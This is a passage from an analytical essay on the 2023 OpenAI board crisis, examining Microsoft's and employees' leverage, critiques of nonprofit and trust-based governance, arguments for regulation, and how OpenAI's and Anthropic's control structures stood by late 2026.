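However, Microsoft was prepared for OpenAI to fail. It had rights to the technology and could have kept running the current models on its own servers. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," Nadella told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023). The prospect of OpenAI's collapse therefore gave the directors little leverage over Microsoft.

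The offer to hire everyone was the threat Microsoft could most easily carry out. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, while Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, or about $33 million for each of some 750 employees. Yet it was less than 1% of Microsoft's $2.75 trillion market value. Nadella said hiring them was not what he preferred, but that the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition".

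The staff could refuse to work, and they had a lot of money at stake. The planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at nearly three times its value earlier that year. After the firing, investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

Microsoft's $25 billion would have matched employees' pay and the shares they had not yet earned. It may not have covered the shares they already owned, so most of them would have done best if Altman returned and the sale went ahead. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and some who signed might have stayed. But the directors could not safely assume that 700 people were bluffing when Microsoft had offered to hire them all.

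Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats," gave Altman more leverage, and "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

The board had poor alternatives. Because of Microsoft's veto, the directors might have needed its consent to wind up OpenAI or combine it with Anthropic. They still won some concessions, such as the investigation of Altman, because only they could legally appoint their successors.

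### Did money decide it?

Katharina Pistor, a professor at Columbia Law School, argued that capital usually wins when people have competing visions for a new product (*In AI, capital wins again*, The Jordan Times, 2023). OpenAI's ethical rules, elaborate structure and principled directors were not enough to prevent that. She compared OpenAI to companies that drop their climate promises when profits are at risk. She expected Microsoft to be in control from then on, because Altman owed Microsoft his job.

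The choice of new directors gives her some support. When Altman asked Microsoft's executives about candidates, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. GeekWire reports that when he was asked in court why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, he said he had not thought safety was the problem. But Larry Summers was appointed even though Microsoft's Brad Smith had called him "too risky", and Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

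Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI but had no say in the firing, so money alone does not fully explain why the board lost. Formally, investors had accepted a weak position. Willison (2023) quotes a hypothetical by Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine in which the board pays OpenAI's investors their capped returns and ends their involvement, and they have "no legal recourse".

Levine's column of 21 November, *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, suggests why the directors' formal control was not enough. A charity can replace its directors fairly easily, he wrote, but it is in trouble if all its staff quit. To be first to build AGI, OpenAI needed people who were excited about AI, and they would resent outsiders telling them to slow down. They also owned valuable shares, which is rare at a charity. Levine thought it was the board's job to be willing to destroy the work if it became unsafe, because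 the staff would be too conflicted to do so. But he guessed that the staff were right in this dispute, and noted that destroying OpenAI would not stop dangerous AI if its competitors hired everyone.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly calls OpenAI's employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders", meaning people or companies that a business cannot do without and that also stand to share in its profits. OpenAI had protected its board against ordinary shareholders, who could do little harm by leaving, but had then given a financial interest to its researchers and to Microsoft, its computing supplier, who could cripple it.

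One possible remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and some dangers might appear only years after the employees had been paid. A company could also pay staff with cash borrowed from lenders who agree to forgo repayment if it keeps to its mission, but few lenders would offer the sums that AI requires.

Pistor's prediction about Microsoft has proved only partly right. Investors did well out of the board's defeat, but Microsoft did not end up in charge of OpenAI. The company pushed for an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis, then gave it up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval to restructure in 2025, and Microsoft came away with a 27% stake and no limit on its returns. But it has no seat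 on the board, and the two companies have since agreed that OpenAI can license its technology to others and sell its products through any cloud provider.

### The unexplained firing

One could also blame the directors rather than the structure. A newspaper column stored by News Sniffer called the firing "largely unexplained", and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, made it more puzzling. That Saturday, he told staff that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a "breakdown in communication", according to Albergotti.

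The directors shared nothing from Sutskever's document with the staff, who had to weigh a leader they knew against an accusation without seeing any evidence. A board with the same powers might have kept more people on its side if it had explained its decision publicly, chosen a successor who supported it, and given Microsoft proper warning. If so, the crisis shows more about how well four directors prepared than about nonprofit control.

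But an explanation would not have changed the financial incentives, because the share sale would still have been in danger and Microsoft would still have wanted the staff. Even Murati, the source of much of the evidence, wanted Altman to stay. When the evidence came out at the 2026 trial, Altman kept his job, although by then he answered to a different board. A good explanation might have won the directors time and some allies, but it probably would not have been enough unless it also persuaded Microsoft to withdraw its offer. The structure is also weak if the board can use its main power only when it makes no serious mistakes.

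### The case for government regulation

A week after the settlement, the legal scholars Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves, whatever their structure. They wrote that a company with customers and investors cannot credibly promise to move slowly. The firing had nearly moved Altman from a company that placed some checks on him to one that would have encouraged him to release products faster. The scholars also expected talented people to avoid employers whose boards might destroy the business.

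Their precedent was cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary standards for decades and software companies kept selling insecure products because security cost money and delayed releases. By 2023 the government had accepted that voluntary standards had failed. Their argument was only that if society wants limits on AI, it has to impose them by law. They took no position on how strict those limits should be, or whether AI needed slowing down at all. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, reached the same conclusion about the need for law in The Economist in 2024.

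One board's failure does not prove that every internal check will fail, and governments have weaknesses too. Stuttaford, writing in National Review, agreed that any regulation should come from outside the company, but warned that regulators have their own agendas and that companies would try to use the rules to their advantage. He wanted OpenAI to become an ordinary business. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst Stuttaford quotes, thought that answering to shareholders keeps "messianic impulses" in check. That may be true of impulses that lose money, but accountability to shareholders does not help with risks that are profitable for the company and fall on other people.

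Feldman's known views fit between these positions, as he expected AI to need government rules but had also helped to design Anthropic's trust.

OpenAI's later history suggests that internal checks and state oversight can overlap. When the company restructured in 2025, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping the company in California. The attorney general could negotiate over these because OpenAI belonged to a charity, which gave the state authority it would not have had over an ordinary start-up.

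### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter argue that directors who are supposed to protect OpenAI's mission may do too much, as well as too little, which is the worry of most critics of OpenAI's structure. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because investors did not choose them and cannot remove them, but they can decide how much profit the company gives up. A company also cannot easily reward them for doing the job well, because nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way they measure profit. The guardians could harm investors and also set back their own cause, a danger Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

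Their earlier example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their differences in private. In 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because it thought those sales went against the mission. Customers boycotted Unilever, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the two sides went to court. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

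Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors and lost their own seats, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers then left and founded competitors.

The first half of that charge is well supported, but the second is less certain. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe. They also assume that the directors acted partly for safety reasons, which WilmerHale's findings dispute. Two companies are a small sample, and one of them had worked well enough for 20 years. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

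They propose a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They admit that guardians whom investors can dismiss are more likely to do too little.

### OpenAI since October 2025

The two best-known designs now differ on this point.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, December 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who guards the mission | The nonprofit parent's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
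| Power over the company's board | Was the controlling board itself | Appoints every director | Appoints most directors |
| Financial stake | What remained after investors' capped returns | About 26% of the shares | None |
| Who can overrule the guardians | No investor or employee | No investor or employee | Founders and employees together, on one reading of the prospectus |

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit is still very strong. Fried and Reiter report that the Foundation can veto major transactions, and that its safety committee can block anything the business does related to safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share would keep the Foundation in control of the company's board even if it sold its whole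 26% stake. Fried and Reiter conclude that the restructuring has done little to reduce the risk of another clash like the one in 2023.

But the people who hold these powers seem less likely to use them. The Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. The 2025 agreement with California required the Foundation to add a director who did not sit on the company's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. After that, two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that two bank chiefs joined OpenAI's boards in July as it considered selling shares to the public in 2027. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance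 of another dramatic termination". A simple majority of the nonprofit's board is also no longer enough to dismiss the chief executive.

The Foundation also has more to lose. Schizer calculated that under the 2023 terms the nonprofit would have received only about 2% of the first $275 billion paid out to the company's backers. Its stake is now worth nearly $200 billion, according to testimony at the trial. That money could do a lot of charitable work, which gives the directors a respectable reason to avoid anything that would lower the share price. The staff can also still leave if they dislike what the board does.

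### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trust, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, was designed so that others could end it. Fried and Reiter describe a provision that lets a large majority of stockholders terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect the provision to deter the trust from acting as OpenAI's directors did.

The threat of lawsuits may deter Anthropic's trustees too much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue the trustees, but that stockholders would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something profitable and unsafe. Anthropic is also exposed to the same kind of pressure as OpenAI, because it pays its staff partly in shares and has taken large investments from Google and Amazon, which supply computing power.

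In practice, the trust has not always had a majority on the board. In October 2026 it had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of its seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the trust kept its right to appoint most of the directors, while the founders received 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The seven founders hold those votes through a single special share, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If those votes count towards ending the trust, outside investors can no longer end it without the founders.

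Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. At OpenAI in 2023, Altman and the staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board. If Mowshowitz is right, their counterparts at Anthropic could overrule the trust by voting.
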